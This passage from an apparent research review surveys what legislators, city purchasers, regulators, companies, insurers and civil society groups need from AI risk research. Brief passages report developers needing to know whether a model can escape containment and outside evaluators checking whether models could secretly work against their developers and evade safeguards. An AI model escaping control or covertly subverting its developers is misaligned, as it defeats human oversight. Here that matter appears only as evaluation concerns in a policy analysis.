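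A more recent six-question poll of the Ohio legislature, conducted in March 2026 and described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, received 40 responses. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, 7% wanted the states to do it and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation would be one person.

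Among the Ohio members, 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more. They might lack facts, have the facts but be torn between saving money and protecting jobs, or not have thought about it because no vote was coming. Research would help most if they lack facts.

Other polls have the same limit. In one, 57% of congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). This helps someone counting votes, but the choice depends heavily on views about the role of government, so a study of AI risk would rarely settle it.

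### What legislators argued about

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. These cases reveal more about information needs than their survey does, because they show where legislators disagreed.

A 2019 Idaho bill originally required that software used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial be free of bias. Opponents doubted that the bias existed, and people also disagreed about whether anyone could verify its absence. The sponsor dropped this requirement but kept a duty to open the tools to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union had told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's own use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. This example interested some members who had earlier opposed the bill. These members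 seem to have needed a local case and a realistic account of what testing could prove.

Business interests as well as evidence influenced the bill. The main trade group for bail insurers helped to draft it, and the group's members stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail.

Illinois's 2019 law on AI analysis of video interviews passed easily because it only required employers to notify applicants and get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses. An estimate of the reporting cost for a firm with 20 employees would have addressed that objection, but it might not have changed many votes because the dispute was becoming partisan.

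Academic testimony may have helped a 2022 Colorado bill restricting facial recognition win some Republican votes, but weak opposition could explain those votes on its own. Six academics testified in favour of the restrictions, and only two witnesses testified against the bill. By contrast, no academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance, which ten insurance associations opposed or sought to change substantially, and it passed on party lines. All these cases are also laws that passed, so they can't show what information was missing when bills failed.

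### Requests from Congress

In Congress, some staff are not yet ready to choose between policy options. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to "do something on AI". A study of one safeguard would be of little use to them until someone had explained what Congress could do. Companies fill this gap with briefings that favour their own interests.

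The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s, produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads. A politically balanced board of 12 legislators approved them. A list of such requests would be better evidence of Congress's demand for technical advice than an opinion poll, because committees had to agree on a subject and use some of the office's limited time. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the team did not fully replace the office.

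The questions legislators ask in private meetings also give some idea of what they want to know. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes members of Congress questioning experts. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, while many worried about Anthropic's Mythos model and its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Because their interests differed this much, a single briefing on "AI risk" would have served them badly.

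Policymakers now put some of their questions to AI instead of people. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that about three in ten federal policymakers use AI to help gather background information. Their questions to chatbots would be an excellent record of what they wanted to know, but outside researchers can't normally see them.

### City officials who buy AI

The most direct evidence comes from city governments. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities who help to buy or oversee AI systems. The interviewers asked them to walk through a purchase and then say what they needed to improve the process. These employees had to decide which products to accept and on what terms.

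Some officials didn't know what to ask a vendor. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give residents false information. A survey would probably miss this need, since nobody on the team had thought of it.

Cities that did have a list of questions often couldn't interpret the answers. One privacy specialist described asking vendors for an R-squared value, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but not knowing whether the reported number was good. Several employees wanted clear thresholds for accuracy and error, but existing guidance deliberately leaves these to each city. Participants also wanted somebody independent to vet products. Vendors test their products on their own private data, so a city can't directly compare the scores of competing tools.

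A threshold would meet a decision need in the strict sense, because comparing a system's score with it would settle whether to buy the system. But the threshold would have to depend on how the system is used. A city might tolerate an error rate in a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection but reject the same rate in a system that sends police to suspected gunshots.

Vendors often refused to provide the information anyway. Some wouldn't give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and others said that basic performance data was proprietary. Whether a refusal mattered depended on who had authority over the purchase. One official whose city required an AI review turned down a vendor for refusing. In other cities, reviewers could not stop purchases, and many went ahead. Free and cheap tools often did not go through the formal buying process. Better research on thresholds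 would help little in those cases unless the city also changed its rules.

The sample leans towards large cities and began with the researchers' own contacts. Small cities probably need more help, since employees there were less likely to know about existing guidance.

### Testing AI on an official's actual tasks

The city employees wanted to know whether a particular product would work for a particular job. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, propose organising research on AI in foreign policy around the same kind of question. They argue that researchers tend to start with a model and a possible failure, then choose tasks that expose that failure. Under their "demand-side" agenda, researchers would instead start with the institution, break its work into bounded tasks, test AI on each, and leave an accountable official to combine the results and decide.

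They have good reasons to avoid a general test of whether AI is "good at diplomacy". Governments conceal what they want and believe, so testers often can't establish the right answer. The possible moves are practically unlimited. Governments also pursue security, trade and their own political survival, so testers would have to decide how much each is worth to produce a single score.

Pozniak and Sania give five examples of suitable tasks: mapping the actors in a dispute and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating policy options, reviewing draft agreements, and tracking whether parties comply. For each type of task, researchers would write a "task card" that defines the situation, the information available, and when the system should express uncertainty. The evaluation would also specify the human's role and the scoring method.

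Suppose a foreign ministry wants AI to review a draft ceasefire. Researchers could check directly whether the system cites the right clauses and finds all the obligations. Experts would have to judge how it handles ambiguous phrases, because negotiators sometimes include them on purpose. The test would not score whether the ceasefire was wise. Researchers would then compare a lawyer working alone, the system alone, and the two together. If the lawyer missed more obligations with the system than without it, the ministry would have a strong reason not to adopt it, however well the system did on its own.

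Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, to see how much work of this kind exists. They found 12 that directly or indirectly evaluated AI for foreign policy, seven of which used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. The small percentage means little because most AI research has nothing to do with foreign policy, but five studies of more realistic settings is very few for decisions that can start or end wars. Governments may have done more of this research in secret.

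The agenda is a promising way to find out what officials need, but it does not yet provide evidence of those needs, because its tasks come from the research literature and Pozniak and Sania report no interviews with diplomats. A ministry might say that its staff do not want help with any of the five tasks, or that its real difficulty is getting permission to use AI on classified documents. Pozniak and Sania also warn that better tests could improve systems that governments use for coercion or deception.

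### Regulators, AI institutes and other countries

The largest survey of regulators covers finance and is the basis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It included 130 central banks and financial authorities, along with firms and AI vendors. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reported that only 24% of the authorities collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

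These authorities do seem worried about the risks. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 59% of regulators named cyber and operational resilience as a risk, compared with 46% of the industry. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* noted that 56% wanted clearer regulation. It is odd to worry about a risk and have no plan to measure the activity that causes it, though some authorities may lack the staff or legal power to collect the data. A regulator that doesn't know which banks use AI to approve loans will struggle to say which studies of AI lending it needs.

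British evidence also suggests that regulators lack capacity. For *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed UK regulators and found shared gaps in knowledge and skills, coordination and resources. *Are regulators fit for AI*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes research in which regulators most often reported a lack of "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in and use new knowledge about AI. Sending more papers to a regulator that lacks this ability could make matters worse.

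*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* lets regulators look for these gaps themselves. But the regulators with the biggest gaps may be the least likely to notice them, as with the Sydney health agencies.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of the government institutes that test advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which experts summarise the scientific evidence for governments, states that policymakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems or how well different safeguards work. This is the experts' judgement about policymakers in general, but it probably applies to the institutes too. Spending is another clue to what governments need. Transformer reported that Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, which suggests that skilled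 staff are among the hardest things for it to get.

Evidence from outside the US and Europe is even thinner. The finance survey was worldwide but covered only one industry. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on officials who buy AI in Kenya, Uganda and the US federal government, which found problems such as poor knowledge of AI risks and a lack of clear standards. Canada has an expert group that advises its policymakers on AI, but that doesn't show what they ask it. A government that buys most of its AI from foreign companies may care more about what it can demand in a contract than about how to regulate developers. Researchers should ask such governments whether this is true before designing research that assumes it.

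### Common needs and differences by role

The best-supported need is for someone independent to check and explain information about particular systems. City employees asked for this directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap across whole governments. Companies already hold much of the raw information, so officials may need a legal right to see it before researchers can help them interpret it.

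Officials also need workable definitions. The state committees struggled to define AI and high risk, and buyers struggled to define what is accurate enough. A third recurring need is evidence on what rules and safeguards achieve, and at what cost. The support for this need is weaker because it comes mostly from legislative disputes and expert judgement, and few studies asked officials about it.

In practice, these needs depend on the official's job, even when the software is the same. A New Jersey senator voting on hiring audits needs to know which products the bill's definition covers and what an audit costs a small employer. The agency that enforces the law would need to know which employers use such tools and would need enough staff to read the audits. A city personnel department choosing a screening tool needs an acceptable error rate and comparable test results before it signs the contract.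 An AI institute that tests the tool's underlying model would need access to the developer's test results, which may not directly help the other three.

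## What do companies that build or use AI need from risk research?

Companies affected by the same law can need different kinds of evidence from risk research. If New Jersey passes S4075, an employer there will have to decide whether to keep its screening tool. The vendor will have to decide what to change, and an auditor what to test. An insurer may have to decide whether to cover the employer against discrimination claims. All of them could read the same paper on biased screening and still not know what to do.

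| User | A typical decision | Evidence that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of advanced models | Whether a model may move from research to staff use or public release | A threshold, and a test that shows whether the model has crossed it |
| Company that deploys bought AI | Whether to buy a tool, and for which tasks | A test of that tool on the company's own kind of work |
| Compliance staff and auditors | Whether the company meets a law or standard | A list of controls (measures that reduce a risk), with an owner and a record for each |
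| Insurer | Whether to cover a system, and at what price | An estimate of how often it will fail and what a failure will cost |

### Early studies of product teams and auditors

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. They asked interviewees to recall a time when their team had found unfair behaviour in a product, and to imagine going back with an oracle that could answer any question. This encouraged people to name needs they assumed nobody could meet. One manager of a translation product wanted to know whether a complaint was part of a severe problem and, if so, to get a hundred more examples so that colleagues would accept that it needed fixing. In the survey, 62% of those asked said that tools for finding such examples would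 be very or extremely useful.

Fairness researchers tended to treat a system's training data as fixed and look for ways to correct the model, whereas most interviewees thought the data was the best place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. Many published methods also required each person's race or gender, which companies often didn't have. Companies selling software to American schools, for example, typically weren't allowed to collect this information.

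A later study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), found a similar imbalance in auditing. It catalogued 390 audit tools and drew on interviews with 35 people who carried out audits or built audit tools. More than 180 of the tools helped auditors set or manage standards and more than 110 measured performance, but only two helped them communicate results. Despite the many standards available, auditors found some too vague to apply. One interviewee at a large technology company wanted regulators to give a legal minimum, then precise and feasible ways to meet it, then best practices for companies that want to go further.

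Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that more companies now employ specialists and test routinely for fairness, but staff still lack training and tools designed for their product and industry. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, nine included participants from Asia and only two ran controlled experiments. This research is therefore a good record of what practitioners in a few Western countries say they need, but it offers little evidence about what would change their decisions.

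### Developers: tests that settle the question in time

The policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023 required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a set capability level, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The policy depended on tests that could show when a model had passed that level. In explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly come close to a capability level but that it could not tell whether they had passed it.

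Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial involving laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

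Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, so better evidence might not have changed that decision. But Anthropic says the uncertainty weakened its attempts to persuade governments and other developers to act. A researcher designing a better test should therefore ask which of these decisions the test is meant to inform, since a government may want stronger proof than a company that has already decided to be cautious.

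Developers also need different evidence at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research the company relies heavily on keeping the model contained, so it needs to know whether the model can escape. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's behaviour, so it needs evidence of how the model behaves. These are the companies' own accounts of their needs, and confidential interviews with the people who make release decisions might reveal different needs.

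### Deployers and compliance staff: what applies to them

A company that buys AI often can't inspect it. Industry interviewees for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) felt they had to trust other companies to comply with the rules. They also disagreed about who was responsible when a system went wrong. Some were certain the AI provider was responsible, even if someone else had supplied the data or built parts of the system. Inside companies, departments worked separately, and it was often unclear who was responsible for compliance. A company will find it hard to act on risk research if nobody there is responsible for doing so.

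Compliance staff may also have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares an international management standard (ISO/IEC 42001), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU's AI Act. It sorts their roles, controls and evidence requirements into a single structure, which could save a company from doing the same work three times. However, the structure is based on a reading of documents, and compliance staff have not tested it yet.

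The most direct recent evidence about risk managers comes from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Between January and April 2026 they consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in finance, consulting, government, research and other fields. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. Compliance teams in finance were relying on news links that people shared informally, and wanted to know which kinds of harm were becoming more common, partly to justify spending on security. Consultants and auditors wanted trends linked to the standards they already used, so that it would be clear how to respond.

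One of their examples shows why a count of incidents isn't enough. Reported crashes involving self-driving vehicles in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the researchers estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A risk manager who saw only the count would think the vehicles were becoming more dangerous.

Of the 19 survey respondents from industry, 14 said that better methods for tracking such changes were "greatly needed". This probably overestimates demand, because the researchers had described their own project before asking whether people needed it. The labels in the survey table may also be the wrong way round, since they show that 10 of the 19 found it fairly or very easy to know which harms were increasing, while the text describes this as one of the tasks that respondents found hardest.

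Of the 44 respondents, 42 said they would use a dashboard of the results if they could trust it. To be trusted, it would need a reproducible method, clear rules for what counts as an incident, openness about gaps in the data, and consistency over time. Some interviewees had little practical use for the method. Those who test models before release set their priorities by what the models can do and when they will be released, and existing frameworks and controls already determined the work of others.

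*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) came closer to identifying what practitioners need to make decisions. Before showing four e-commerce practitioners a dashboard, it gave them real audit records and asked what they would want to find out. The practitioners then used the dashboard, ranked the findings and described what evidence they would need before acting. Four people can't represent an industry, but other researchers could follow the same order of steps.

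### Insurers: how often and how much

Insurers have perhaps the most exact need, because they have to turn a risk into a price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a simplified formula for insuring AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little human oversight:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

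Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often one happens per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance that one fault will affect many customers at once.

Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles 500,000 conversations a year and makes a costly mistake in one of every 100,000, at $20,000 each. The expected annual loss is 5 × $20,000 = $100,000. If the three adjustments are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.25 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is about $183,000. The premium would double if a test showed that mistakes were twice as common, but a paper showing only that such agents sometimes make mistakes would not change it.

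Insurers would normally get the probability of a loss from past claims, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that no systematic record of claims for AI agents exists yet, so it uses invented scenarios to estimate the size of losses. Trout and colleagues propose testing the particular system in place of claims data, simulating normal use to estimate how often it fails and deliberately attacking it to estimate how bad a failure could be. Nobody can yet know how well test results predict claims, and a study comparing the two would be very useful to insurers.

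Even with good tests of individual systems, insurers would still face the problem of shared faults. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes independent losses in its conditions for insuring a risk, because an insurer relies on most customers not claiming at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could lead many customers to claim in the same week. Insurers therefore also need research on which failures spread across customers.

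Trout and colleagues include people from insurers, brokers and AI developers, so they have relevant expertise, but the lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. Their paper is a plan for the industry rather than a survey of what underwriters want. Many underwriters may not feel the need yet. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

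### From a catalogue to a particular system

Much AI risk research consists of general catalogues. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), for example, collects 831 measures from 13 documents. A compliance officer at the New Jersey employer who consulted it would still have to work out which measures apply to a screening tool, whether the employer or the vendor should carry them out, and which would reduce discrimination. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) adds measures used in real incidents, but a company's use of a measure doesn't show that it worked.

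How a catalogue is organised also affects who finds it useful. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), from the auditing company that studied New York's hiring audits, observes that IBM's catalogue sorts risks by stage of development. This suits developers but makes compliance harder, because regulators sort risks by type of harm. Tools can also be too general. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on past projects and a workshop, concludes that general tools for detecting bias often don't meet the certification requirements of high-stakes industries. It also calls for a better understanding of why companies don't adopt these tools.

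Catalogues do meet one need by showing people what they might have missed. Many of the teams Holstein and colleagues interviewed worried about their blind spots, and 67% of the survey respondents who were asked said tools for pooling knowledge of fairness problems would be very or extremely useful. A catalogue can meet some of this need at the start of a project, before the team has to choose between controls.

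Fairness toolkits are a case where practitioners did use general research. These software packages, many of them free, calculate measures of fairness for a particular model. In early studies, researchers often had to introduce practitioners to the tools. Deng and colleagues found that adoption has since grown, and cite a study in which fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially when their employers helped them learn the toolkits. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 auditors in which 62% used existing tools such as these, though only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

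Many practitioners adopted early fairness tools, even though Holstein and colleagues had complained that the tools' design seemed to depend more on which methods were available than on what practitioners needed. This casts some doubt on the view that useful research has to start from users' needs. Practitioners probably adopted the tools because they could get an answer about their own models, and because some employers gave staff time and a reason to use them. Their adoption doesn't show that products became fairer.

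### What companies won't disclose

Holstein and colleagues had trouble recruiting interviewees. Some contacts feared that the press would learn which company had a problem, and others worried about revealing trade secrets. Some distrusted researchers because they thought researchers had gained from criticising products publicly when they could have helped to fix them. The team promised anonymity, destroyed recordings after transcribing them and let people check their quotations, but many contacts still declined.

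The people who took part were probably unusually keen to fix fairness problems, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge. Studies like this can show the needs of motivated staff, but they are likely to miss companies that would prefer not to look for problems. A better test would be of little use in such a company unless a law or a customer required it.

Auditors face similar limits. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that developers choose whether to give outside auditors access to their models, and that people mostly judge auditors informally, by reputation. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in people who are willing to say nice things. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that specialist audit firms don't publish their lists of risks or how they apply them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two audits tested the same thing.

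Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's stated reasons for removing text from published risk reports include public safety and privacy, as well as legal compliance and intellectual property. But a reader can't tell from a blank passage which reason applied.

Insurers may be able to get more information than researchers can. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers charge much less to companies that give testers deeper access. But the resulting data might stay private. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost, so insurers may have the best figures while legislators and researchers can't see them.

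### Questions companies would rather not ask

Researchers who concentrate on what companies need may neglect other questions. An employer will want to know how to get its screening tool through an audit, but may be less interested in whether it should screen people with software at all. Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audits may rule out remedies such as abolishing the system.

Criteria that are sensible for one decision can also narrow what a company studies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited the risks it tracked to those that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dealt with persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Slow discrimination in hiring would probably have failed several of the criteria, even if it affected millions of people. eWeek's *OpenAI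 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so these criteria may not last.

Practitioners' priorities also differ from the public's. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. Researchers who took their questions only from practitioners might therefore give these subjects too little attention. Measuring any such effect would require data on how research topics change when companies help to choose them.

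Companies sometimes give access to researchers who ask uncomfortable questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give outside evaluators access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. One evaluator, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish its findings. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The agreements followed serious security incidents and political pressure, so they are weak evidence that companies would invite such questions unprompted.

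The best argument for serving companies is that research protects people only if it is used. If a product team can't apply a finding, its software will go on rejecting the same applicants. This argument is more persuasive when a team wants to fix a problem but doesn't know how, as was true of many of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees, than when a company would lose money by finding out about the problem.

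It also assumes that the company is the only possible user. Ojewale and colleagues point to early audits in which outside journalists, academics and campaigners examined facial recognition and criminal risk scores. These audits fuelled public campaigns and sometimes led to changes in the systems. New Jersey's employers and their vendors might not want a study of whether applicants do better when no software screens them, but a senator voting on S4075 could use it.

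## What do civil society organisations need, and who is left out?

Civil society organisations, such as rights groups, unions and consumer associations, use research to support lawsuits, campaigns and replies to government consultations, as campaigners did with the early audits of facial recognition. They also speak for people affected by AI, such as job applicants whose résumés are rejected by software.

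Researchers can ask a civil society group that uses research the same questions they would ask a regulator or an insurer: what it has to decide, by when, and which finding would change its choice. A rights group considering suing a New Jersey employer needs to know whether that employer's tool rejects women more often than men. A paper showing that such tools often discriminate would help it less. A group with two weeks to answer a consultation needs a short summary of existing evidence, since no new study could be ready in time.

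When a civil society group speaks for job applicants, researchers need to engage with it differently. The group knows things about rejected applicants that researchers don't, and it can reasonably expect a say in what is studied, so researchers have to involve it before they settle on a question. They also have to check how well it represents applicants. A group preparing a lawsuit will want the clearest case of discrimination, while many applicants may just want to know why the employer turned them down.

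### Requests to the US AI Safety Institute

In September 2024, academics and civil society leaders met staff of the US AI Safety Institute, a ten-month-old government body that mainly tested AI models. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosted the meeting and published a summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

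The participants agreed that threats to national security and cybersecurity could be serious, but they wanted the institute to work on harms from current AI too, such as failures in water systems and biased language models. They also wanted it to test models in the settings where people use them, since the same model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. They asked to see how developers had used test results when building the next version of a model. They proposed a shared database of AI harms that independent researchers could analyse, and suggested that governments offer civil society groups incentives to contribute.

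Most of these requests concern what the institute should do. The database and the reports on developers would most directly help groups make their own decisions. For example, a group could use the database to see which products people complain about most and choose where to campaign. Some participants doubted that governments should ask groups to list harms at all, and thought a better exercise would examine how AI changes who holds power.

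The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so it is hard to tell who wanted what. At least nine of the 15 organisations listed as participants were universities or research organisations. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, was one of the few that directly represent people at risk of discrimination.

### The steps of an engagement framework

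The most detailed guidance on involving affected people in AI is the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a legal non-profit, and SocietyInside. ECNL developed it with more than 300 individuals and groups and revised it in September 2025. The framework is for organisations that design AI products, but a research team could follow most of it.

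It begins with a *shared purpose*, an aim that goes beyond the organiser's own interests. For a study of hiring audits, this might be to find out whether audits change who gets hired. The organiser then designs a *trustworthy process* in four steps:

1. Discuss people's worries and admit what can't change. Participants may expect another box-ticking exercise, and developers may fear delay. If some decisions are already final, people should know before they agree to take part.

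2. Decide when to engage. People have most influence while the purpose is still open, but the organiser should also return to them once the product is in use.

3. Decide whom to engage, starting with those most affected. The framework's tests ask who is directly, indirectly or potentially affected, whose help the project needs, and who has relevant expertise or experience.

4. Choose methods that suit those people. This can mean paying them, translating documents or offering childcare.

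The last part, *visible impact*, has five phases. The organiser wins support from the colleagues who would have to act, then analyses what participants said and decides what to accept. It tells participants what changed and why it rejected their other suggestions. It then collects and acts on their reactions, and finally evaluates the whole process with their help.

ECNL tried the framework in 2023 and 2024 with the social media company Discord and the city of Amsterdam. Amsterdam was developing "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. A panel of residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers so that people would notice the bikes, and the city added them. This change can be traced to the panel, but it is fairly small compared with deciding whether bikes should scan the streets at all. Discord promised to use the feedback and report on changes to its products. Both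 accounts come from the framework's developers, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

The framework also allows *proxies*, people or organisations that can describe a group's experiences without belonging to it, such as charities, academics and carers. Researchers will often need them, because rejected applicants are harder to find than organisations. But researchers who interview only an organisation's staff learn what the staff think applicants want, which may differ from what applicants themselves would say.

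### Asking the public directly

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked forty Americans with no professional link to AI how to prevent harms that generative AI might cause through the news media. The researchers chose ten such harms, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction. Each participant read three short stories, written by a language model, that illustrated different harms. For each story, they named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do.

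The researchers merged similar answers and dropped those that no policy could bring about, such as families discussing the news together. This left 228 proposals, covering 12 types of responsible party and 41 types of action. Another 86 Americans then rated how much they agreed with a selection of the proposals and how much priority each deserved.

| Responsible party | Share of all proposals | Share of the five highest priorities for each harm |
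|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

People most often suggested actions for government, but gave those actions lower priority. This may be partly because bans and strict limits scored badly, and only government could impose some of the bans. Fact-checking was the most common action among the top priorities. Only one person suggested that companies should get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, but agreement with this idea averaged 6.24 out of 7.

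The study shows that ordinary people can suggest responsible parties that regulation tends to overlook, such as schools and unions. It is a weaker guide to priorities, because average agreement across all the proposals was 5.65 out of 7, and best–worst scaling is meant to avoid such uniformly high scores. Each proposal received an average of only about 16 ratings, so small differences in rank mean little.

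Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that neither sample was representative. The participants were members of the public rather than people whom AI had harmed. The researchers used a language model to turn the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. A policy expert on their own team judged whether these were useful, so it would be sensible to test them next with a legislator's staff. A similar survey of job seekers could show whether they expect the employer, the vendor or the state to act when software rejects them unfairly.

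### Consultation for show

Organisations can ask people for their views without intending to act on them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the goals that official guidance sets for stakeholder involvement with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

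Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. In the survey, only 11% of respondents said their team involved stakeholders for that reason, whereas 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. 32% said it affected people who don't use the system, such as applicants screened by an employer's software, and 11% had involved them.

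Companies most often involved outsiders through prototype and usability tests, which usually happen after a company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to set a system's objective. One described pressure to get the answers managers wanted.

Kallina and colleagues also found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether the company involved that group. This is weak evidence about the public, since 4% of 130 is only about five respondents. Most participants were men and most were in the UK. But the researchers advertised the study as one about stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about the subject, and practice elsewhere may be worse.

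Companies can have good reasons to run narrow usability tests, but a test becomes a sham when the company presents it as giving the public a say. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, argues that the value of engagement depends on how the company treats people, whether the balance of power between them changes, and what comes out of it, not just on whether the company talked to outsiders. Engagement that falls short in these respects can exploit people's unpaid work and make a harmful product look respectable.

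*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of participation. In consultation, a team gathers views much as it would in ordinary user research. Inclusion gives everyone involved some influence over the product, and collaboration lets them shape its purpose and scope through a long-term partnership. For example, a team studying hiring audits would be consulting applicants if it showed them a finished questionnaire, and collaborating with them if they helped decide what the study should measure.

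### Payment, feedback and a share in the decision

One reply to this criticism is to pay people to take part. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Gloria Washington of Howard University said that communities often join the conversation only after something has harmed them, and too often have to give their own time and money. Washington's project to collect recordings of African American English lacked money to pay participants, which made it harder to win their trust. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend paying civil society groups as well as individuals. An independent funder would be a better source of money than a company, because a group that relies on a company's fees may become reluctant to criticise it.

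According to ECNL and SocietyInside, people don't expect an organisation to adopt every suggestion, but they do want to know why it rejected theirs. Companies sometimes fail to explain because the staff who run the engagement aren't on the product team and never find out what happened to the suggestions. A research team could avoid this problem by logging each suggestion, what the team decided and why.

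Sharing decisions with communities is the hardest remedy to arrange. At the same workshop, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan described giving communities decision-making power from the outset, instead of asking for their views after the main choices have been made. Participants may disagree with one another, as Park points out, and somebody still has to choose. Companies also have little reason to give up control, so Kallina and colleagues suggest legal requirements, such as making developers report at the start how they agreed a system's objective with affected communities. Legal requirements have the best chance of reaching companies that aren't already interested, though some would no doubt treat them as more paperwork.

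### The EU's code of practice

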